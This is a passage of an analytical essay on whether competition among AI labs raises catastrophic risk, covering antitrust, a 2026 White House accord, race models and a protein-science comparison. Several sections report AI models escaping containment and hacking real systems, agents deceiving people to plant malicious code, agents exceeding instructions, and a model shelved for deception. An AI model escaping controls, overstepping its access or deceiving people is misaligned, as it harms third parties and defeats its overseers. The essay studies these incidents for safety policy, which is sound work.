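Preferring guidance to an exemption makes sense for ordinary research, because an exemption could shelter companies that used safety as a pretext to divide up a market, while guidance would leave courts free to punish them. But guidance may be too weak for a joint pause, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei urged AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted the US government to arrange talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals that day. But OpenAI's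 Sam Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a statement, signed in July by senior employees of several labs, that asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

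Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives praising an essay in public is fairly weak evidence of one. As far as public reporting shows, no court has ruled on the case.

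### Obstacle or excuse?

A skeptic could say that antitrust law gives the labs a respectable excuse to avoid cooperation they don't want anyway. They can publish alignment methods without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a waiver, and the research act already protects many joint projects. A lab that wanted to do more could have asked the Justice Department for its opinion. A waiver also wouldn't remove the commercial reasons for keeping training methods secret.

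The opposing argument is that cautious lawyers respond to the risk of a lawsuit even when the company would probably win. A 2026 Lawfare article argues that this legal uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating on safety. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies shrink, delay or never start. Anthropic asked for clearer rules in 2024, well before the lawsuit. The lawsuit also gives companies a concrete reason to worry, since it came within a week of some public statements.

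Antitrust law probably deters labs from pausing jointly, and perhaps also from testing each other's unreleased models, which could reveal a competitor's plans. It explains much less convincingly why a lab doesn't publish an alignment method or a negative result. Clearer law would therefore do more to help labs slow down together than to help findings spread.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. Under the accord, an internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent board members should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed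 to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

These meetings could help findings spread by giving researchers a routine way to hear what other labs have tried. If one company's good practice became a standard, competitors that ignored it might have to explain why. If the companies created a formal standards organization, its work would get the same lenient treatment under the research act as a joint research venture. But companies that set standards by consensus may agree only to what they all do already.

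The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese lab signed it. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only "a start". Press accounts of the short text mention no duty to share alignment methods and no penalty for ignoring the standards. They also mention no protection from antitrust lawsuits, and a president's signature can't stop subscribers from suing.

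An auditor under the accord would check whether a company's own controls work as intended, so a company could pass even if a rival had a much better alignment method. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board with access to several labs might spot such gaps, but Trump didn't say who would sit on it.

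### Would one project share more?

A pooled project would remove most of these obstacles for the labs that joined it. Its researchers could see every result and ask the inventor of a method for help. They would share one training system, so they wouldn't have to adapt each method to several. Section 1 of the Sherman Act wouldn't restrict what they told one another, because it doesn't cover agreements within one company. The merger that created the project would still have to comply with a separate antitrust law, unless Congress made an exception.

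Teams inside the project wouldn't automatically share findings, though. Its managers might keep them apart to limit the damage from a leak, as the Manhattan Project's managers did.

A single project without rivals would have less reason to share its findings with outsiders, because it wouldn't need to publish to attract researchers or look responsible. A government that treated the project as a matter of national security might classify much of its research. After the Second World War, Congress made information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government.

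That kind of secrecy would be harmful if academics and nonprofits have the ideas least like the labs' own. If they needed the project's papers or models for their work, secrecy could eliminate the benefit of their independence.

The project's leaders could publish alignment findings and keep capabilities findings secret, but many methods advance both, and officials would probably withhold findings when in doubt. They would also have to decide what to tell foreign labs. At present, researchers at Moonshot can read Anthropic's published alignment work the day it appears.

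## When every added lab is another chance of catastrophe

Even if the labs shared every finding immediately, each would still train and test its own powerful models, and any of those models could cause the disaster that alignment research is meant to prevent.

Additional labs add risk even if competition doesn't make any of them careless. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe on its way to some new level of capability, and takes the same precautions however many rivals it has. If the labs' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5% with one lab, 14% with three and 30% with seven. If three labs merged, they would take the dangerous step once instead of three times. With more computing power they might take a bigger step, but the merger would still lower the total risk unless that one attempt was nearly three times as dangerous as a single lab's.

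### The best lab and the worst lab

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount available isn't always the sum of what people contribute. With a "best-shot" good, only the largest contribution counts. If several teams look for a cure, one success is enough. With a "weakest-link" good, only the smallest counts. If each household on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

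Discovering an alignment method is a best-shot problem, because one lab's success is enough if other labs can use the method. Deploying AI safely is often a weakest-link problem, because one lab's dangerous system could harm everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point about countries. The loser of an ordinary arms race suffers while its rival gains, but if AI escapes human control, the winner loses too.

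Adding labs widens the gap between the best and the worst. If each lab gets a random score from 0 to 100 for the quality of its safety work, a single lab scores 50 on average. With five labs, the best averages 83 and the worst 17, though the typical lab is no better or worse than before.

Deployment stops being a weakest-link problem if careful labs can contain a careless lab's mistakes. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Such defenses could work against an AI that breaks into computers clumsily, but they are much less reassuring if the rogue AI is also the most capable one.

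Hirshleifer found that people who contribute voluntarily neglect weakest-link goods, such as a sea wall, less than best-shot goods, such as a cure for a disease. Someone who lets their stretch of the wall crumble knows that no neighbor can make up for it, whereas a team looking for a cure can hope that another team will find it. By that reasoning, labs should be more tempted to neglect alignment research than caution. But this assumes that contributors recognize the danger, and AI labs disagree about how dangerous their models are.

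### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when any member of a group can act alone. In its example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

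For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a few, thinking they would do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests.

In the mathematical version, each agent's estimate of a plan's value equals the true value plus a random error. Bostrom and colleagues consider a plan with a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has a 16% chance of mistaking this bad plan for a good one. The chance that at least one agent makes the mistake grows with the number of agents, just as the chance of a breakthrough does. The chance of a mistake reaches about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

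In the case of AI labs, the agents are the labs and the plan is to release a model that isn't safe enough. If one lab would wrongly release it 16% of the time, at least one of five labs deciding separately would do so 58% of the time. If the five labs took a binding majority vote instead, a wrong release would require at least three mistaken labs, which would happen only about 3% of the time. Whether extra labs make a wrong release more likely therefore depends on whether they decide separately or together.

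Labs could also correct for the curse without a vote. In another version of the model, a lone agent does best to act whenever it estimates the plan's value to be above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. An agent that sees nobody else acting should suspect that its own estimate is wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse isn't a flaw in collective action as such, and that agents who allow for it can avoid it.

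A company would need unusual humility to hold back a profitable model because its own confidence might be a fluke. Labs would also find it hard to vote on a release, since antitrust law makes a joint decision to delay a product risky. Biology has a precedent from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines. OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, and to push for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop.

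*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that much historical progress came from people who did things most of their contemporaries opposed, and that a rule against acting alone might have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this objection has some force. It is a good argument for letting researchers pursue unpopular alignment ideas, where a mistake wastes a grant, but it gives little support to letting any lab deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe. The benefits of past successes depended on people surviving the failures.

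The curse also makes it hard to pause development. If a pause works only when every lab joins, the lab that sees the least danger can make it fail. Even if each of five labs independently has an 80% chance of deciding that a pause is necessary, all five will agree only 33% of the time.

### Discovery and catastrophe in one model

Suppose each lab makes one attempt. It finds a solution with probability *p*, causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, or does neither. The chance that none of *N* independent labs causes a catastrophe is (1 − *q*)^*N*. In some of those cases nobody finds a solution either, which happens with probability (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. Subtracting gives the chance of a solution and no catastrophe:

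(1 − *q*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*

The table uses *p* = 20%. This figure and both values of *q* are invented to show how the model works.

| Labs | Solution and no catastrophe, *q* = 5% | Catastrophe, *q* = 5% | Solution and no catastrophe, *q* = 15% | Catastrophe, *q* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 44% | 14% | 34% | 39% |
| 4 | 50% | 19% | 34% | 48% |
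| 7 | 56% | 30% | 27% | 68% |
| 10 | 54% | 40% | 18% | 80% |

When *q* is 5%, the best number of labs is seven, which gives about a 56% chance of success. When *q* is 15%, the best number is four, which gives about a 34% chance.

A new lab helps if it finds a solution when all the others have failed harmlessly, and does harm if it causes a catastrophe when another lab has succeeded. When *q* is 5%, an eighth lab adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome through the first case and subtracts 2.8 through the second, so seven labs is narrowly the best number.

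The model counts a harmless failure as equally bad as a catastrophe, which favors having more labs. When *q* is 15%, adding a fourth lab raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point and the chance of catastrophe by nine points. Few people would accept that trade if they could try again later. If a harmless failure is worth half as much as a success, the best number of labs falls from seven to four when *q* is 5%, and from four to one when *q* is 15%. People should therefore want fewer labs if they think humanity will get another chance after a harmless failure.

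### Shared risks and early solutions

The labs' risks may not be independent. For example, the danger could come entirely from something they all do, so that the chance of a catastrophe is *q* whether there is one lab or ten. If each lab keeps its 20% chance of a solution, and the labs' discoveries are otherwise independent, the chance of success becomes (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *p*/(1 − *q*))^*N*). Each extra lab then helps, because it adds a chance of discovery without adding danger.

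A solution found early could also protect the labs that come later. Suppose the labs reach the dangerous level one after another, and the first to find a solution immediately shares it with the rest, which ends the danger. The chance that a solution comes before a catastrophe is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*). More labs always help here too, but they can't raise the chance above 80% when *q* is 5%, or above 57% when *q* is 15%.

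| Chance of a solution and no catastrophe | One lab | Four labs | Seven labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate risks, *q* = 5% | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| Separate risks, *q* = 15% | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| One shared risk, *q* = 5% | 20% | 58% | 77% |
| One shared risk, *q* = 15% | 20% | 56% | 72% |
| Early solution protects the rest, *q* = 5% | 20% | 55% | 69% |
| Early solution protects the rest, *q* = 15% | 20% | 47% | 54% |

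Both changes favor having several labs, but both are optimistic. The leading labs are weeks apart and take months to adopt each other's methods, so a solution at one might come too late for the others. Labs similar enough to share their risks would probably also share their successes. In the least favorable case, the labs all find a solution or all miss it, but their accidents are independent, so every lab after the first adds only risk.

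### Learning from small failures

People who favor several labs can reply that more labs will have more small failures, which everyone can learn from before a large one happens. If each lab has an independent 30% chance of a visible, harmless failure in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure among five labs is 83%.

More labs bring the first failure sooner, but they don't make it more likely to be small. If nine failures in ten are small, the first has a 90% chance of being small, however many labs there are. An earlier failure is useful if it happens while models are still too weak to do much damage, and if the other labs change what they are doing in response.

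In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so an extra lab can add risk before it has sold anything.

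OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is the best example of the learning that supporters of parallel development hope for. Researchers also learned that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI, which one lab's failure couldn't have shown.

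The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a few days later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. In the worst case, an agent deceived people to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

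Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent, and the difference between the companies may be smaller than it looks.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it admits that it didn't reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had published its disclosure only four days before the trouble began, and its full report was still a month away, so it would be harsh to blame AISI for missing the lesson. But if a specialist safety institute can repeat a mistake so soon after a public warning, so can busy companies. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring and checking its old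 tests for similar behavior. It published a further analysis of Mythos 5's behavior in October.

OpenAI made bigger changes. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, because many of the agents in July had kept trying tasks that no model had ever solved. Other labs could copy that idea. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face. The company was also worried about the hacking ability of its unreleased Astra model.

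Anthropic, by contrast, said days before OpenAI's announcement that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could be right about their own models. Anthropic's models had reached the internet because staff connected them by accident, while OpenAI's had found a way out themselves. So the incidents seem to share one cause, models that pursue a task past its limits, but each also had a separate cause in its lab's security.

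Labs can also be slow to learn from their own failures. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the July problem in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July didn't understand them. On September 20, after the company had strengthened its safeguards, another research model got out of a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Later that week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Within hours it paused training for the second time in three months, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Rivals can't learn from a July failure until they hear about it, which in this case was late September.

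### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is also part of what makes an agent useful.

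The lab caught this small failure before customers were exposed to it, and the episode shows that a lab's *q* can change. In November OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. The extra weeks may well have helped, at least with cheating on ordinary tasks.

Jain told other labs which behavior to look for, but not what in the training had produced it. The decision also applied only to OpenAI. If five labs each have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and one of them eliminates its risk, their combined risk falls from 56% to 48%. Each of the five would have to cut its risk to about 1% for them together to be no more dangerous than a single lab with a 5% risk.

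## Whether competition takes time and effort from alignment

Several labs can be more dangerous than one even if each behaves as it would alone. But companies also respond to each other. A lab that expects a rival to release a better model next month may cut its safety tests short or move alignment researchers onto its next product. It may instead do more safety testing and alignment research if customers and job candidates prefer the more careful company. Most formal models of AI races predict that rivalry makes labs less careful, but evidence from real behavior is scarcer and more mixed.

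### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Most later models start from this paper.

Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The teams' "enmity" toward each other ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

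A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to fail if it wins. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If that is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. Safety falls as more teams join because each team is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins.

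The table uses an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 3. The gap between the best and worst possible teams is then three times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's | 30% | 54% |

Information raises the danger in this example because, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. That lead averages 1 with two teams but only 0.5 with five.

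More teams don't always raise the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and they seldom win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a special case and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

Reducing enmity also helps. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies pledge half, and value the chosen causes as much as their own profits, their effective enmity halves. In the bottom row of the table, the chance of disaster would fall from 30% to 16% with two teams and from 54% to 33% with five. Companies can also own shares in each other. Google has a stake in Anthropic,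 so it would get some of the rewards if Anthropic won.

### When it helps to know where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of two competing countries, a parameter *m* sets how decisive a lead is. A country that leads by half a point has a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10.

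They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the danger. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because the one behind is unlikely to catch up, but they cut back sharply on safety when they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public reduces the overall danger unless the race is very decisive.

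The leading AI labs are in the worse position, because public rankings show them that they are only weeks or months apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, as most frontier models are. But the labs have overtaken one another several times without any of them winning for good, which suggests that a small lead doesn't decide much yet.

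Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. The more the loser affects the outcome, the more dangerous the race, because safety becomes a public good that each side hopes the other will provide. A lab in third place can still lose control of a model during testing, so this version fits AI labs better than the original model, in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

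### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed total of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. The first company to build artificial general intelligence then does so sooner, and its system is more likely to be catastrophic.

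The simplest argument for several labs assumes that 1,000 alignment researchers divided among four companies would all keep working on alignment. The model poses a serious problem for this argument, because in it the companies would reassign some of those researchers to capabilities.

Also, once the number of firms passes a critical point, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose money by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, whether or not it raced. Nine firms are racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. A tenth firm would raise that chance to 50% by joining, and would have a one-in-ten chance of winning a $100 billion prize if there were no catastrophe. It expects to lose $45 billion if it joins and $49 billion if it stays out, so it joins.

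Dziuda gives this explanation for the race in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It would also explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it. Her coauthor Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that applies to all of them would ease the pressure to keep up.

Giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies there are. Below the critical number, companies spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk, while above it the risk rises. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help, partly because private companies would respond by being more cautious.

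### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else to

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each have a new AI that might be unsafe. Each company can release its AI now or first test it privately for a period. A company that releases first gets a larger share of the market, and everyone soon learns whether its product is safe.

Premature release is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. A company gains from going first mainly when its rival's product is also safe, because if the rival's product were unsafe, the company would get those customers anyway. Suppose each product has an 80% chance of being safe. The chance that both are safe is 64% if the products are unrelated, but 80% if they are essentially the same. Similar companies therefore have more to gain by rushing. The frontier labs share methods, which already makes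 them less useful as separate attempts at alignment and could also make the labs hastier.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If two products share the same risks, one company's release also tests the other's product, so each may wait for the other to go first. Choi and colleagues find that this happens when private tests are unreliable. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies first rush, then hold back hoping to learn from each other, and finally agree that nobody should release.

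This model's encouraging account of waiting to learn from a rival assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice. But an AI system that has copied itself onto other people's computers may be impossible to withdraw, in which case the company that waited suffers too.

### When two firms would rather pause

Rivals can also restrain each other without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than the companies can advance. While the more capable company is above the threshold, both face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

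If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, they pace themselves, so neither goes beyond the threshold when they are level, and a company that gets ahead may stop and wait. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A company holds back because it knows its rival would respond to a sprint by sprinting too.

Suppose profits would grow by 50% a year if both companies raced, and alignment research moves at 60% of their top speed. Keeping to the threshold would cost them 40% of that growth, or 20 percentage points a year. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is constant, two equally advanced companies are better off both keeping to the threshold only when that rate exceeds 20% a year. The public would surely want them to hold back at a far lower risk. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost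 profits, and note that companies that cared about other people's losses would find restraint easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that information about rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and never get to respond. Labs compete for years, so it probably matters more that they can notice when a rival speeds up and respond. They can quickly see the models their rivals release, but not the ones kept for internal use.

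Faster alignment progress also favors pacing. If alignment research moved at 80% of the companies' top speed instead of 60%, two companies that are level would prefer to pace together at any disaster rate above 10%. A wider range of alignment research could therefore reduce racing, although Fudenberg and Koh take the pace of safety as given.

### Two labs, three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab always spends 5% of its computing power on safety and decides how to divide the rest between capabilities research and serving customers.

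The danger comes partly from having a capable model and partly from training a more capable one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
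| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The common rule in the first row sets the speed that would be most profitable for the labs as a group. Gan doesn't count harm to anyone outside the labs, so a rule designed to protect the public could be stricter.

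A lab keeps slowing down as long as another month's delay reduces the danger by more than some minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. For a common rule, the hurdle is just the cost of receiving profits a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing lab's hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is that monthly cost, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of becoming the commercial leader, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that depends on who leads.

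The first term is larger than *r* because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. With three labs, each counts one third of that danger, so the term is three times *r*, or 0.75%. The second term arises because a month's delay shifts part of a lab's chance of winning to its rivals, which adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab therefore refuses any delay that reduces the danger by less than about 8.3% a month, a hurdle 33 times as high as the common rule's. With two labs the hurdle is 5.0%, and with four it is 10.6%.

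The last row of the table shows how much competing for the lead matters. If a lab's speed did not affect its chance of becoming the leader, three labs would take 55 months, even though each would still ignore two thirds of the danger it created.

One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three slowed to the speed of the common rule, the others would cut the share of their computing power used for capabilities from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that bound them all. In this case, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that rivals respond to a credible slowdown by slowing down themselves, but not by enough to reduce the risk as much as a common rule would.

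Devoting more computing power to safety is also less effective in a race. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects little change in speed from the White House Accord, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast labs develop.

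### What full publication would do

Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow all the way to the speed of the common rule if each of them immediately published everything it learned about capabilities. No lab could get ahead, because its rivals would have every discovery the same day. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a lab that sped up would increase the danger from every lab's models and have to weigh that whole increase against the benefit.

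This is a very different proposal from sharing alignment findings, which labs could do while keeping their profitable discoveries private. Gan lists three ways real publication would fall short: labs would publish late, they would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read what they published. If American labs slowed down while a Chinese lab used their published discoveries to catch up, the competition would return. A company that expects to gain nothing from its discoveries may also stop funding research, which would slow capabilities but might end much of its alignment work.

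### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% and the 18 months for three racing labs are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose the value of *κ* that makes three labs race at that speed. The model's own results are the differences between that case and the others, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

If the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. That reduction of 21 percentage points is still large, but it is down from 69. No value of *κ* can explain the assumed speed if the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs is below about 12%, or if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. If the prize for leadership makes up 25% of the industry's value instead of 50%, three labs spend only 8% of their computing power on capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%.

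The 69 months are even harder to take literally. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it would grow almost 3,000-fold while they spent nearly none of it on better models. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge would keep growing at the same rate. If alignment researchers need more capable models to learn from, they would learn much less during a near halt than Gan assumes. A rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year is easier to imagine, and in Gan's model it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

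Safety effort is fixed at 5% in this model, so labs can't compete by being safer, and a frightened lab can only slow down rather than put more people on alignment.

The effect of adding labs also depends on whether each one adds to the industry's total danger. In Gan's main version, total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs, so each new lab reduces the others' share of it. Gan also tries a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, added labs can slow each other down, because each has less chance of winning the prize and relatively more to lose in a catastrophe. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause an accident.

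### What the race models leave out

In all these models, labs increase safety by spending effort or letting time pass. None of them includes the possibility that having several labs makes a breakthrough more likely.

Going from two labs to three raises Gan's chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To cancel out that increase, the third lab would need about a 29% chance of discovering a method that removes the danger completely when the others had failed to find one. This rough calculation assumes that all the labs would adopt the method in time. A lab that trains similar models in similar ways to the others seems unlikely to have that high a chance.

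The fourth lab needs only about a 7% chance, and the fifth does no further harm, because the labs are already going as fast as they can. This result depends on Gan's assumption that a new lab doesn't add danger of its own. Still, the result suggests that the number of labs matters most when there are few, and that merging five labs into four would do little to slow a race.

The models also leave out how labs use extra time, which matters a great deal if Soares is right that some alignment research must be done in sequence.

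### Rushed work in structural biology

No one can observe the same AI development both with and without competition, but science offers a partial comparison, since researchers often compete to publish first. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experiment could resolve.

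Important proteins attract more competitors. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams. Projects typically took 1.8 years, and scientists finished the more promising structures about two and a half months sooner than the less promising ones, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

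Important proteins might be harder to study, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for size and complexity, the effect on quality shrank by only about 10%. They also found lower quality on the more promising projects when they compared projects led by the same scientist.

Hill and Stein's best test uses publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals and had less reason to care about being first. Their work was about as good as everyone else's on unpromising proteins but clearly better on promising ones. Using these groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes scientists finish the most promising structures more than four months faster and lowers the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

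The comparison isn't perfect, because the public groups tended to choose simpler proteins and may have cared somewhat about priority too. But a separate survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports the same explanation. They randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, and researchers who thought they had more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

This is good evidence that able, well-meaning researchers cut corners when they fear losing a race, especially on the most important work. The long-run harm in biology was mainly financial, because other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost Hill and Stein estimate in the billions of dollars. An AI lab that skips a check on a dangerous model might not get a second attempt. Its customers also can't see how many checks it skipped, whereas biologists could see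 a structure's quality score.

The public groups resemble the joint institute for alignment research that some people have proposed. They did careful work on important problems without a race. They also released results sooner on average, partly because they usually didn't write them up as papers.

### A race experiment

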